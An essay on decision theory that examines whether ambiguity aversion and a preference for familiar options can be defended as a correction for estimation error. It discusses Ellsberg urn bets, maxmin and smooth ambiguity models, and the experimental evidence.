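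Suppose the bettor's utility for money is its square root, so that $100 gives her a utility of 10, and the unknown urn is equally likely to hold 30 or 70 winning balls out of 100. If it holds 30, her expected utility is 3 and the bet is worth a sure $9 to her. If it holds 70, her expected utility is 7 and the bet is worth $49. These values average $29, which is $4 more than the $25 that the bet on the 50:50 urn is worth. But she doesn't know whether she holds the $9 bet or the $49 one, and her aversion to that risk lowers the unknown urn's value by $4. Both urns therefore give her an expected utility of 5, and she is indifferent between them. In the formula, A is negative and cancels the part that comes from risk aversion.

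The error-correction account therefore gives no direct reason to prefer the known urn when the bettor's uncertainty about the unknown urn is symmetric. It can still support Al-Najjar and Weinstein's indirect explanation, that the preference is a habit carried over from situations outside the laboratory.

### When the familiar option really is better

For someone who isn't risk averse, only the sign of A matters. In the next table, the trams and the noise are the same as before, but the value of the bus changes. Each figure is the commuter's average result.

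| Value of the bus | Best margin | Naive rule | Fixed margin of 4 | Best margin used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| −1 | −4 | −0.06 | −0.46 | 0.06 |

When the bus is exactly average, she should follow the naive rule. When it is worse than average, the best margin is negative, and she should take the tram unless its estimate is more than 4 points below the bus's value. If her bus is equally likely to be worth 1, 0 or −1, a fixed preference for the familiar is worse than no correction. She averages 0.28 if she always requires a margin of 4 points, compared with 0.41 under the naive rule.

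So the habit is justified only if there is some reason to think that familiar options are better. Past selection is often that reason. If the commuter once tried two lines picked at random and kept the better one, she can expect it to be worth about 1.13, or about 2.3 if she kept the best of five. People mostly keep jobs, doctors and restaurants that have served them tolerably well, so what they still have is usually better than a random alternative. This reason disappears if somebody else assigned the option to them, or if they took the first one they came across. It also weakens when conditions have changed since they chose. For example, a bus line that was the best of five a decade ago may have lost half its drivers.

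Caution can also help the commuter more when someone else selects which options she sees. Suppose an advertising agency sends her leaflets only for trams that she will score above 1. Under the naive rule she takes every one of them and averages 0.85. The best margin is still 4, because a leaflet that scores 5 is the same evidence whether or not the agency discarded the lower-scoring ones. But with that margin she now averages 1.14, so the benefit of caution on each choice rises from 0.12 to 0.30.

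A promoter who picks the most flattering of three independent reviews of the same tram changes the best margin. The review the commuter reads is then 3.4 points too high on average, and she must subtract that first. Promoted trams may also be worse than average, if good trams fill up without advertising. If their average value is −1 instead of 0, the bus's average advantage is 2 and the best margin is 8. A general suspicion of novelties is most useful here, because the person offering them gains from the commuter's mistakes.

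Caution can help even when the cautious option is no better on average, if mistakes in one direction do more harm. Compte and Postlewaite consider someone who must report how much oil a field holds and who loses the square of her error plus an extra penalty for each unit by which she overshoots. She should report less than she estimates, and the larger her errors tend to be, the more she should subtract. If the extra penalty is 4 per unit, she should subtract 0.57 when the standard deviation of her errors is 1 and 0.83 when it is 4. She can do this without knowing how much oil a typical field contains.

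The best margin also depends on how noisy the estimate is. Suppose the bus is again worth 1, but the commuter has ridden the tram for a few weeks and the noise variance in her estimate has fallen to 1. The best margin is now 0.25, and she gets about 1.32 with either that margin or the naive rule. If she keeps the margin of 4 from when she had only a leaflet, she gets 1.05. This loss is more than twice what the margin of 4 gained her over the naive rule earlier.

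Compte and Postlewaite stress that the agent must correctly perceive which option is harder to judge. If she labelled options "familiar" and "unfamiliar" at random, or if her sense of difficulty were unrelated to her actual mistakes, she would do best with the naive rule. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive uncertainty*, measured something close to this sense by asking people how unsure they were about which decision was best for them. The reported uncertainty varied systematically with the probabilities in the problem, so people do seem to register that some problems are harder for them than others. The defence of caution also requires a person's doubts to be greater where her errors are greater. This condition may fail when, for example, a commuter who has seen twenty advertisements for the tram feels that she knows it well, even if they have not helped her judge it more accurately.

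It is also unclear what value to use for r. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, asked people how much they would pay for lotteries. The size of the stakes affected whether people bid above or below a lottery's average payoff, and by how much. They fit the results with a model in which people neither like nor dislike risk and adapt as well as they can to noise in their own thinking. If they are right, some of what economists measure as risk aversion is already a correction for noise. A commuter who used her measured risk aversion as r in the formula for the margin could then be correcting for the same noise twice.

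### Putting the correction into perception

The commuter might see trams as 4 points worse than her evidence suggests, instead of demanding a lead of 4 points. She would then average 1.06 by taking whichever option looked better, while someone with unbiased impressions who chose the same way would average 0.94. An agent who acts on her impressions without correcting them therefore does best when those impressions are biased.

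Steiner and Stewart (2016), in *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, develop this idea for choices between gambles. Perception that is correct on average leaves the optimizer's curse in place, so they ask which pattern of perception would serve a person best. The best pattern includes giving unlikely events more weight than their probability and likely events less, which psychologists had already observed in people's choices. In prospect theory, the best-known description of such choices, this weighting is one of the main departures from expected utility, and Steiner and Stewart explain it as a correction for the curse.

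The connection with status quo bias is less secure. In the abstract of the 2014 working version, Steiner and Stewart listed status quo bias among the features of the best perception, along with an S-shaped valuation of gains and losses relative to a reference point. In the abstract of the published article, they mention only the weighting of probabilities. The omission doesn't retract the claim, but the published article is a better source for the general argument that unbiased perception overvalues whatever an agent chooses than for the claim that keeping the status quo is optimal.

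Gossner and Steiner later reached a related conclusion: when an agent can't avoid errors of perception, the perception that costs her least is biased.

### Ideal agents and limited ones

Distinguishing ideal reasoners from limited ones could settle the dispute over ambiguity aversion, since each side may be right about a different kind of agent. On this view, a limited agent should not always do what an ideal one would, even when she can work out what that is.

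Tax theory has a similar case. In a standard model where the government knows the highest income that anyone will earn, the best marginal tax rate at that income is zero. A government that can't calculate the rest of the ideal schedule has little reason to add a zero top rate to the schedule it uses. Similarly, an ideal commuter doesn't penalize the tram for being unfamiliar, because she has already shrunk her estimate for it. If a limited commuter drops the penalty but keeps her raw estimates, her result falls from 1.06 to 0.94, which is worse than if she never considered trams.

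Compte and Postlewaite make the same point against Savage. In their view, maximising expected utility on one's own beliefs is one rule among others, and should be judged by how well people fare when they follow it. It is the best rule if the beliefs are accurate, but if they are noisy, a person who makes all her choices consistent with them may only be making her mistakes consistent.

Compte and Postlewaite grant, however, that someone who was certain she had made no estimation error would have no reason to be cautious. A limited agent is cautious because she cannot distinguish finely enough between the kinds of problem she faces. The argument for caution weakens as she gets better at telling them apart.

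## Whether a rational agent may dislike ambiguity for its own sake

The error-correction defence makes caution depend on mistakes, but many economists defend ambiguity aversion as a taste. They hold that a person may prefer known odds to unknown ones, much as she may prefer a steady income to a fluctuating one. The error-correction defence gave the bettor no direct reason to prefer a 50:50 urn to one equally likely to hold 30 or 70 winning balls, but a taste for known odds would give her one.

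### Judging each bet by its worst case

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this taste its best-known mathematical form, maxmin expected utility. The agent starts with a set C of probability assignments, all of which she takes seriously, and values an option f by the lowest expected utility it has under any of them:

value of f = minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P

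She then picks the option with the highest value. If C contains only one assignment, this is ordinary expected utility.

In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, every assignment in C gives red a probability of 1/3. Black has some probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has probability 2/3 − b. Winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0.

| Bet | Pays on | Expected utility | Worst b | Maxmin value |
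|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 10/3 | any | 3.33 |
| II | black | 10b | 0 | 0 |
| III | red or yellow | 10(1 − b) | 2/3 | 3.33 |
| IV | black or yellow | 20/3 | any | 6.67 |

The agent prefers Bet I to Bet II and Bet IV to Bet III, as most people do, because she judges Bet II as if there were no black balls and Bet III as if there were no yellow ones. By the same rule, if she thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%, she values a bet on either colour from that urn at 4 and a bet on either colour from the 50:50 urn at 5.

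Ellsberg's formula, which mixes the best guess with the worst reasonable case, is a version of the maxmin rule. It gives the same scores as maxmin applied to a smaller set C, in which each assignment has moved part of the way toward the best guess.

A small C can mean either that the agent knows a lot or that she doesn't much mind ambiguity. The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) separates the two. The agent gives each assignment a weight for how plausible it is, calculates the option's expected utility under each, passes these figures through a function φ and averages the results:

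value of f = weighted average of φ(expected utility of f under P)

The weights represent her beliefs, and the shape of φ represents her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, she maximises ordinary expected utility. If it flattens as it rises, she is ambiguity averse. With the urn that holds either 30 or 70 winning balls, her expected utility is 3 or 7. If φ is the square root function, she averages √3 and √7 to get about 2.19, which is the square root of 4.79. She therefore values the urn at 4.79, below its average of 5, and prefers the 50:50 urn. A more sharply curved φ lowers this value towards 3, the maxmin value.

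Either model describes a person who would accept a lower average in return for known odds even if her average were exactly right.

### Sir Percy's coin

On the forum LessWrong, Nate Soares (So8res) describes an argument with a friend he calls Sir Percy, who follows the maxmin rule. Sir Percy knows only that a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet wins him 60 cents on heads and loses him 50 on tails, and a second bet does the reverse. He rejects the first because it would lose 6 cents on average if the probability of heads were 0.4, and the second because it would lose the same amount if the probability were 0.6. Anyone who assigned a single probability to heads would want at least one of the bets. Sir Percy replies that he would gladly take both together, which guarantees him 10 cents. Soares observes that in life one bet may expire before the other is offered, so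 Sir Percy could end up with neither.

Soares also describes an example by the philosophers Gärdenfors and Sahlin that makes a dislike of ambiguity look more reasonable. In one tennis match, the bettor knows the players are evenly matched. In another, she knows nothing about them. In a third, she knows that one player is far better but not which one. She should give each player in each match a one-half probability of winning, yet many people would rather bet on the first match. Soares suspects that part of this preference has other causes, such as the unpleasantness of sitting through a lopsided match after backing the loser. He adds that someone with ordinary probabilities still sees the matches differently, since she expects a close contest in the first and a rout in the third, but this difference doesn't affect the value of a bet on the winner.

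In the first of four planned posts on the subject, Soares states his conclusion that a rational agent can be ambiguity-averse, but that in humans the aversion is a bias. He allows that it may be a useful habit for overconfident people, which is close to the error-correction defence, but warns against inventing evolutionary stories to fit.

### Plans that unfold over time

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that disliking ambiguity looks reasonable only because Ellsberg's bets are settled in one step. In their main example, the bettor may pay a nonrefundable fee S before someone draws a ball from the three-colour urn. If the ball is yellow, she receives 10 if she paid and nothing otherwise. If it isn't yellow, she learns this and then bets on red or black for a prize of 10.

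| Plan | Red | Black | Yellow | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't pay, bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Don't pay, bet on black | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay, bet on red | 10 − S | −S | 10 − S | 3.33 − S |
| Pay, bet on black | −S | 10 − S | 10 − S | 6.67 − S |

If the fee is 3, her best plan is to pay and bet on black, which is worth 3.67. If the fee is 4, that plan is worth only 2.67, so she keeps her money and bets on red. If she always carries out her plan, she bets on black after paying the fee and on red after declining, even though the urn, the news and the prize are the same when she bets. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare her to students who let money they can't recover influence their next decision.

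The comparison is a little unfair. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi points out that the fee only determines which branch the agent ends up in, and that she would bet differently in the two branches even if the fee were zero. She is influenced by the payment she would have received on yellow, which gave a bet on black known odds when she planned it. Once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, this protection is worthless, but she still acts on it.

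She can avoid this by dropping her plan and choosing again once she learns that the ball is not yellow. If she updates every assignment in C by Bayes' rule, the probability of red is then between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3. The worst-case expected payoff is now 3.33 for red and 0 for black, so she bets on red.

A second problem is that this can lead her to refuse free information. Suppose that yellow pays 10 whichever color she bets on, there is no fee, and she can choose to be told, before she bets, whether the ball is yellow. If she isn't told, she bets on black and holds Bet IV, worth 6.67 to her. If she is told, she will bet on red whenever the ball isn't yellow, which amounts to holding Bet III, worth 3.33. She would therefore give up as much as 3.33 to avoid being told. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who found herself refusing to look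 at data should be embarrassed.

Someone who doesn't foresee her own change of mind does worse still. She might turn down Bet III and pay a small charge to enter the game with the news, because she plans to bet on black. When she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she bets on red instead. She ends up with Bet III minus the charge, which is worse than Bet III whatever colour comes up.

Hanany and Klibanoff proposed that the agent should update in whatever way keeps her to her original plan. With a fee of 3, the bettor who has paid must discard every assignment that gives black a probability below 1/6. After the news, she thinks the probability of black is between 1/3 and 2/3, and betting on black is as good as betting on red. The bettor who hasn't paid discards nothing and thinks the probability is between 0 and 2/3, although both bettors started with the same beliefs and heard the same news.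 Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that these sets of probabilities are not beliefs in the usual sense, because beliefs should change only in response to facts, and these sets also depend on what the bettor wanted.

Epstein and Schneider avoid reversals by restricting the kinds of news to which they apply their model. They require C to contain every assignment formed by taking the probability of the news from one member of C and the probabilities given the news from another. In Ellsberg's urn, when the news is "not yellow", one such assignment gives red a probability of 1/9, even though 30 of the 90 balls are known to be red. The model therefore covers a bettor who learns whether the ball is red, but not one who learns whether it is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the second kind of news is ordinary and that a theory of rational choice should cover it.

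### What the defenders give up

Siniscalchi accepts the arithmetic and regards it as a consequence of a known trade-off. A theorist might want to allow every attitude to ambiguity, to have an agent's choice at each point depend only on what can still happen, and to have the agent carry out the plans she made at the start. Savage's sure-thing principle is equivalent to the last two requirements together, and the Ellsberg choices violate it. A theorist who allows those choices without restriction must therefore give up at least one of the two requirements. Siniscalchi gives up the requirement that agents always carry out their plans, and has the agent choose the best plan among those she will follow.

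On this view, the bettor refuses the news because hearing it leaves the bet to her later self, who will choose differently, and not because she dislikes information. Siniscalchi changes the game to separate the effect of the information from the effect of leaving the choice to her later self. Without the news, she can now choose only Bet III or a bet that pays on black alone. With it, she could collect on yellow and bet on black otherwise, which amounts to Bet IV. If she could commit to this plan, the news would raise the value of her position from 3.33 to 6.67. If she can't, she will switch to red and end up with Bet III again, so she gains nothing from the news. In general, an agent who can commit never loses by hearing more, because she can commit to ignoring it.

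Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated an appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who throws away her cigarettes is protecting herself from a craving she can't reason away, but a person builds her own way of thinking about uncertainty and can change it if it makes her pay to avoid information. Siniscalchi answers that the craving and the bettor's later preference for red both come from processes in the brain, and he sees no useful distinction between them. He accepts their test of rationality, which is whether a choice survives reflection. But if the bettor has reflected and kept her preferences, he thinks theorists who are still embarrassed for her are expressing their own taste.

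Much depends on how many people would keep their aversion to ambiguity after seeing what they lose by it, and neither side's examples can settle that. Siniscalchi ends by asking for experiments on how people behave when ambiguity unfolds over time.

Siniscalchi is less comfortable with Hanany and Klibanoff's solution. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls, at most 30 black ones and the rest yellow, and the bettor will again learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing between red and black. If she is also paid when the ball is yellow, betting on black is among her best plans, and to keep to it she must rule out every mix of colours except 30 of each. If she is paid nothing for yellow, she rules out none. So after the same news, she has precise probabilities in one case and vague ones in the other. Siniscalchi finds this hard to reconcile with Ellsberg's idea that ambiguity is a quality of a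 person's information.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, question whether consistency is enough to make beliefs rational. They imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites", two words that mean nothing to the listener, and ask her for the probability that all cydophines are abordites. She can pick a number and bet consistently on it, but they don't think this would make the number rational. A person can also satisfy Savage's axioms while being certain that smoking is harmless. Gilboa and colleagues want beliefs to fit the evidence and be consistent with one another, and they think these demands can conflict.

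Their more serious case is a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. They argue that it would be irrational for her to choose some probabilities arbitrarily and act on them. She could follow the profession's default practice unless there is a good reason to depart from it, or she could compare worst cases, as the maxmin rule does. They admit that the first option justifies something like status quo bias and the second violates the sure-thing principle, but they claim that following Savage's axioms with invented probabilities isn't perfectly rational either.

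*Objective and Subjective Rationality* makes a related distinction between choices that the evidence supports and choices that someone has to make anyway. An option is objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternatives under every assignment in C, and subjectively rational if its worst case is at least as good as theirs. Bet III beats Bet IV if there are fewer than 30 black balls, and loses to it if there are more. So neither bet is objectively rational when the other is available, and only IV is subjectively rational.

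Gilboa and colleagues also think that the sure-thing principle is less compelling for the two-urn bets than for the three-colour ones. In the three-colour urn, the event that should make no difference is drawing a yellow ball, which the bettor can see. Showing that the two-urn bettor violates the principle requires an event such as "black from the known urn and red from the unknown one, or the reverse". She will never find out whether this event occurred, because she draws from only one urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples all use the three-colour urn, where the principle is harder to give up.

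Nehring proposes that a rational agent facing ambiguity aims for robustness and may break the usual consistency conditions to achieve it. He regards ambiguity aversion as a "semi-rational" response for an agent who must be consistent.

| Position | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Al-Najjar and Weinstein | The claim that the Ellsberg choices are rational |
| Siniscalchi | The requirement that people always carry out their plans |
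| Hanany and Klibanoff | The requirement that only what can still happen should matter |
| Epstein and Schneider | Some kinds of news, or some attitudes to ambiguity |
| Gilboa and colleagues | The claim that consistent preferences are enough for rationality |

Al-Najjar and Weinstein agree that the standard theory offers no guidance on where probabilities should come from, and they call the question important. But they argue that it doesn't help to treat the answer as a matter of taste, and they would reserve caution mainly for dealings with people who may know the odds better.

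### The same charges against a caution margin

A commuter who takes the tram only if its estimate beats the bus's by 4 points is also being cautious about something she understands poorly, but the objections about sunk costs and updating do not apply to her. A fee she has already paid lowers the value of both lines equally, so the tram's lead is unchanged. She has one estimate for the tram, separate from her 4-point margin, and she revises it only when she learns something.

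The charge about information does apply if she can't change her margin. The margin of 4 that suited her when she had only a leaflet served her slightly worse after she had ridden the tram, so she would have been very slightly better off refusing a free trial pass. But she can fix this by lowering the margin, without giving up anything she cares about. A maxmin bettor who wants to welcome free news, however, must either be able to commit herself in advance or give up some of her dislike of ambiguity.

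The commuter has a worse problem if she applies her margin to Ellsberg's urn and marks down every bet with vague odds. She then prefers IV to III by the size of the markdown. Suppose her best guess is that half of the 60 balls are black. When she hears that the ball isn't yellow, red and black look equally likely and equally vague, so adding one cent to the prize for red makes her abandon a plan she had preferred by much more than a cent. The error-correction defence doesn't require her to stand by this choice, and she can admit that she misapplied a useful habit.

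The commuter can also learn from her own results that her margin is too large. Someone with a taste for known odds could not learn from any record of results that the taste is too strong, because they already accept worse results on average in exchange for known odds.

### Ambiguity about one's own contribution

Paying for known odds with one's own money is different from doing so at other people's expense. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022) examine altruists who care about how much difference they themselves make. This often leads to the same choices as caring about how well things turn out, but the paper shows that the two can lead to different choices under uncertainty. It also shows that adding risk aversion about one's own difference leads to choosing stochastically dominated options, meaning that an available alternative is at least as likely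 to reach every level of success and more likely to reach some.

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit the north or the south coast. A rescue boat in the north would save 10 people if the storm hit there. If a donor paid to move it south, it would save 11 people if the storm hit there. In either place, it would save nobody if the storm hit the other coast. Moving the boat is clearly better, since it replaces an even chance of saving 10 people with an even chance of saving 11. But compared with doing nothing, moving the boat would lead to either 11 more people being saved or 10 fewer. If the donor is risk averse enough about the difference she makes, she will leave the boat where it is.

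Greaves and colleagues also find a strong form of collective defeat, in which a group of ambiguity-averse people produces a worse result by the standards of benevolence. Sir Percy's bets show how this might happen. Suppose one donor can fund a project that saves 60 people in a wet year and kills 50 in a dry one, and another can fund a project that does the reverse. Together the projects would save 10 people for certain. If the probability of a wet year is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, each donor sees that her own project might lead to an average net loss of 6 lives, and both refuse.

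A donor who dislikes ambiguity can also reverse her choice by changing what she measures. Suppose a virus would kill 10 people if it reached a district, and the probability that it arrives is between 0.2 and 0.8. She can pay for a vaccine that would save all 10 or for a clinic that is certain to save 4 other people. If she applies the maxmin rule to the number of lives she saves, the vaccine saves 2 expected lives at worst and the clinic saves 4, so she funds the clinic. If she applies it to the total number of deaths, funding the clinic leaves 8 expected deaths at worst, while funding the vaccine leaves exactly 4, so she funds the vaccine. Her dislike of ambiguity is the same in both cases. Her choice changes because the vaccine removes the uncertainty about total deaths, even though the number of lives it saves is uncertain.

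These problems don't affect a donor who is ambiguity averse only about the total. They also don't affect a donor who marks down a noisy estimate of a programme's effect, as GiveWell did with deworming, and then chooses the programme with the highest corrected estimate. She wants the best result and is trying to predict it more accurately.

A donor who cares about the difference she makes must decide what would have happened without her. *Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this privileges a default option. Almost any action might backfire in countless ways, so a donor who is risk averse about her difference may end up doing nothing, and if the default is the status quo, she will favour it. Some of the post's arguments also apply to ambiguity aversion about one's difference. A donor with this aversion may favour the default even if she understands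 its consequences no better than those of the alternative, and the error-correction defence does not justify her preference in that case.

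## What the urn experiments say about the error-correction explanation

If a bettor can choose which colour to bet on in Ellsberg's unknown urn and has no reason to favour either, she estimates her chance of winning at one half, and shrinking that estimate toward one half doesn't change it. If she has a hunch that red is more common and bets on it, the hunch may be mostly noise, but a correct adjustment only lowers her estimate toward one half, never below it. The unknown urn is therefore at least as good a bet as the 50:50 urn.

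The error-correction explanation has to treat a person's preference for the 50:50 urn as a useful habit applied where it doesn't help. Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead attribute the preference to a habit of suspicion, and a third explanation is that people simply like known odds. The three explanations predict different choices when an experimenter changes the bet.

| Change to the bet | Habit of marking down what is hard to judge | Suspicion of whoever set the odds | Taste for known odds |
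|---|---|---|---|
| The bettor names her own colour | Aversion remains | Aversion fades, unless suspicion is an unthinking habit | Aversion remains |
| The odds are known but hard to work out | Aversion appears | No aversion | No aversion |
| Someone else already knows the answer | No change | Stronger aversion | No change |
| The bettor is good at probability | Weaker aversion | No change | No change |

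### Naming one's own colour

In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) took several steps to remove any reason for suspicion. Each of their 501 participants picked a personal colour before reading any instructions. The bag with unknown contents was already full, the experimenters did not know what was in it, and participants could look inside afterwards. In the version closest to Ellsberg's, with two colours and €20 for a correct bet, 44 of 72 participants (61%) still chose the bag with known contents. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in thirteen.

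Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found larger majorities preferring the 50:50 urn: 71% of 200 people recruited online, and 68% of 567 German students who had a chance of winning a €50 gift card. These participants also named their own colours.

A considered belief that someone has rigged the urn can't explain these choices, but an unthinking habit of suspicion still can. That explanation predicts the same result here as the others do, so we need other experiments to tell them apart.

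### When someone else knows the answer

Fox and colleagues describe an experiment by Chow and Sarin (2002) in which people bet on which of two apples had more seeds. Participants would pay more for the bet while the apples were whole than after someone had sliced them open and counted the seeds. The bettor's guess is equally good in both cases, so correcting for her own errors should not change what she would pay. Suspicion explains the result better, because after the count someone else knows which apple has more seeds.

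The results of Heath and Tversky (1991) only partly fit the error-correction explanation. Students who considered themselves ignorant about politics would rather bet on a draw of poker chips than on their own election forecasts, even when they judged the chances equal. Caution about noisy estimates would produce this preference. But students who felt knowledgeable about football would rather bet on a team they gave, say, a 70% chance than on an urn with exactly 70 winning chips in 100. An agent who corrected for her errors would, if anything, prefer the urn. She picked the team because it looked like the winner, so her 70% is probably a little high.

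Heath and Tversky attributed the pattern to credit and blame, since losing through ignorance is more embarrassing than losing by chance, and winning through knowledge is more gratifying. Later experiments support this explanation. Curley and colleagues (1986) found stronger ambiguity aversion when others were watching. Trautmann and colleagues (2008) found that it shrank or vanished when the observers didn't know which outcome the bettor wanted, and so couldn't tell whether she had chosen well. An audience doesn't make an estimate any noisier, so the error-correction defence doesn't explain this part of the behaviour.

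The error-correction explanation also does not easily explain the best-known result in this line of work, from Fox and Tversky (1995). When people evaluated a bet with known odds and a bet with vague odds side by side, they valued the vague one less. When separate groups each evaluated only one of the bets, the difference shrank or disappeared. Fox and Tversky attributed this to comparative ignorance, meaning that people dislike betting on something when they feel they know less about it than about something else, or less than other people do.

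Someone who prices a vague bet on its own is still comparing it with a sum of money, and few options are more familiar than money. So I don't think a defender can easily argue that a caution margin has nothing to act on here because it is by definition a comparison between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one. A taste for known odds has the same difficulty explaining the result, and so does suspicion, since the urn is just as open to tampering when it is the only one offered. The result suggests that, whatever causes the aversion, people need a reminder of how little they know before they act on it.

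### Odds that are known but hard to work out

Halevy (2007) found evidence that seemed to favour the error-correction defence. He had people price compound lotteries, in which one chance event decides the odds of the next. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a bettor draws from an urn with 25 red balls in 100 or one with 75. Her overall chance of drawing red is one half, as in the 50:50 urn, but she has to work that out. People who were indifferent between Ellsberg's urns tended to price compound lotteries like simple ones, and people who avoided the unknown urn tended not to. Halevy concluded that failing to reduce a compound lottery to its overall odds underlies the Ellsberg choices. If so, the aversion is a reaction to a calculation that people find difficult, which is close to what the defence claims.

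Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, tested whether the link holds for people who can do the calculation. They compared 84 actuaries, recruited at an international congress in Berlin, with 125 students at Bocconi University. Everyone chose a colour and then, for each of several decks of cards, stated the sure amount they valued as much as a bet on that colour. The prize was €200 for the actuaries, one in ten of whom was paid, and €20 for the students. The table shows how much less, on average, people valued each bet than a bet on a deck with equal numbers of red and black cards.

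| Deck | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, with a known 50% chance of each | −0.7% | 1.0% |
| 25% or 75% red, with a known 50% chance of each | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| All red or all black, chances unknown | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| 25% or 75% red, chances unknown | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Ellsberg's deck, any mix of red and black | 19.0% | 19.1% |

Students marked down the compound bet with known odds by 13.6%. Actuaries marked it down by 2.3%, which was not reliably different from zero. Yet both groups marked down Ellsberg's deck by 19%. An actuary with the average attitude who valued the plain 50:50 bet at €80 would have valued Ellsberg's deck at about €65. The correlation between disliking the harder compound bet and disliking Ellsberg's deck was 0.48 among students and 0.11 among actuaries.

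The third row is the hardest for the error-correction defence to explain. A deck that is all red or all black needs no calculation, and an actuary free to choose her colour can surely see that her chances are even, yet she still gives up 12%. Actuaries differ from students in age, income and experience as well as training, so the comparison doesn't isolate skill. But if the aversion were mainly a response to bettors' own mistakes, the actuaries should have shown less of it than the students.

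The actuaries' caution could still be a professional habit. An insurer that charges its best estimate for every policy will sell most easily where that estimate is too low, so actuaries have good reason to add a margin to their prices when the odds are vague. This explanation would keep the claim that caution is useful in its own setting, but it would give up the idea that people drop the habit as they get better at judging when it applies.

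Experiments that teach people to reduce compound lotteries have had mixed results on the same point. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the teaching removed people's dislike of compound lotteries but not their ambiguity aversion. Halevy (2015), using different methods, found that the teaching seemed to reduce ambiguity aversion in about half of his participants.

Fox and colleagues instead used a vague bet with only one stage. Alongside the 50:50 urn, they offered two bets on an urn with 101 chips in an unknown mix of red and black. One paid if a single drawn chip matched the bettor's colour, and the other paid if most of the chips did. By symmetry, both have a one-half chance of winning. If people dislike compound lotteries, they should prefer the bet on the majority, which involves no draw. But among people who ranked the 50:50 urn above both vague bets, 65% of the online group and 56%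 of the students preferred the draw.

Fox and colleagues conclude that people dislike betting on things that are knowable but that they don't know, and that adding some pure chance makes such a bet more attractive. Another reading is that people avoid the majority bet because its chance of winning is more uncertain. Depending on the contents of the urn, a single draw might have a 30% or a 60% chance of winning, but a majority bet is already either won or lost. An agent who marks down an option in proportion to how far its true value may lie from her estimate would rank the bets as most of these people did. So would someone with smooth ambiguity aversion. The ranking therefore counts against confusion over compound lotteries, but it doesn't show whether people are correcting for possible errors in their estimates or simply dislike ambiguity.

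Their experiment with a football match supports the defence better, because behaviour varied with knowledge. Residents of Münster chose between betting that Cologne would beat Augsburg and betting that bookmakers currently favoured Cologne, then chose between bets on the opposite outcomes. Anyone with consistent probabilities who picks the match the first time should pick the bookmakers the second time. Among the 332 people who said they knew nothing about the match, 45% bet on the match both times and 19% bet on the bookmakers both times. Among those who rated their knowledge highest, the shares were 25% and 10%, though there were only 20 of them.

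### Marking down what one is unsure of

*Caution in the Face of Complexity* (de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that people habitually mark down options that are hard to judge. In one of its experiments, a bet paid $30 if a computer drew a purple ball. Participants had to combine several pieces of information using Bayes' rule to find the chance of purple, which was one half. A second bet was identical except that the colours were swapped.

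A mistake in the calculation should make one bet look better than it is and the other worse. Yet participants valued both below a plain 50:50 bet, at an average of $12.70 compared with $14.30. The gap disappeared when other participants saw the same arithmetic with the steps made obvious.

De Clippel and colleagues also measured people's doubt about their own answers, which Enke and Graeber call cognitive uncertainty. Enke and Graeber ask someone who has just valued a lottery at $12, for example, how certain she is that it is worth between $11.50 and $12.50 to her. In the updating experiment, this doubt averaged 35% with the hard version of the bet and 15% with the easy one. Each dollar by which people marked down an Ellsberg bet was associated with 38 cents of markdown on the hard bet among those with high doubt, and 11 cents among those with low doubt.

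In these experiments nobody could have rigged the odds, and the information on the screen fixed them exactly. People still placed a lower value on what they found hard to judge, and those who did so most tended both to doubt their answers and to avoid Ellsberg's urn. The over-extended habit would produce this pattern, which the rival explanations do not predict. The habit is still wrong for this bet, because a proper correction would have moved every estimate toward one half and lowered neither bet below the plain one. Even the participants who correctly answered one half marked the bets down by $0.79 on average, and most of them reported some doubt about their answer.

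### Small chances of winning

Experiments with small chances can separate a blunt markdown from a correction that works in both directions. Enke and Graeber model a person who doesn't work out her best decision exactly but gets a noisy impression of it, which she combines with a default, the decision she would make without thinking:

average decision = λ × best decision + (1 − λ) × default

The weight λ is smaller when the problem is harder for her. This is the shrinkage formula with the default as the prior mean. If the default lies in the middle, she treats small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. In Enke and Graeber's experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, people with more cognitive uncertainty distorted chances more in this way, and the median decision of people who reported no cognitive uncertainty showed practically no distortion.

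The published experiments cover lotteries with known odds, updating tasks and economic forecasts. An earlier version by Enke and Graeber put the default at 50:50 and reported that people with more cognitive uncertainty compressed probabilities more when the odds were ambiguous. For urns, the model predicts that people will seek ambiguity when winning is unlikely and avoid it when winning is likely. If people instead applied a fixed penalty to ambiguity, they would avoid it at all odds. They would also do so if they suspected the urn was rigged, since someone could rig it even when winning was already unlikely.

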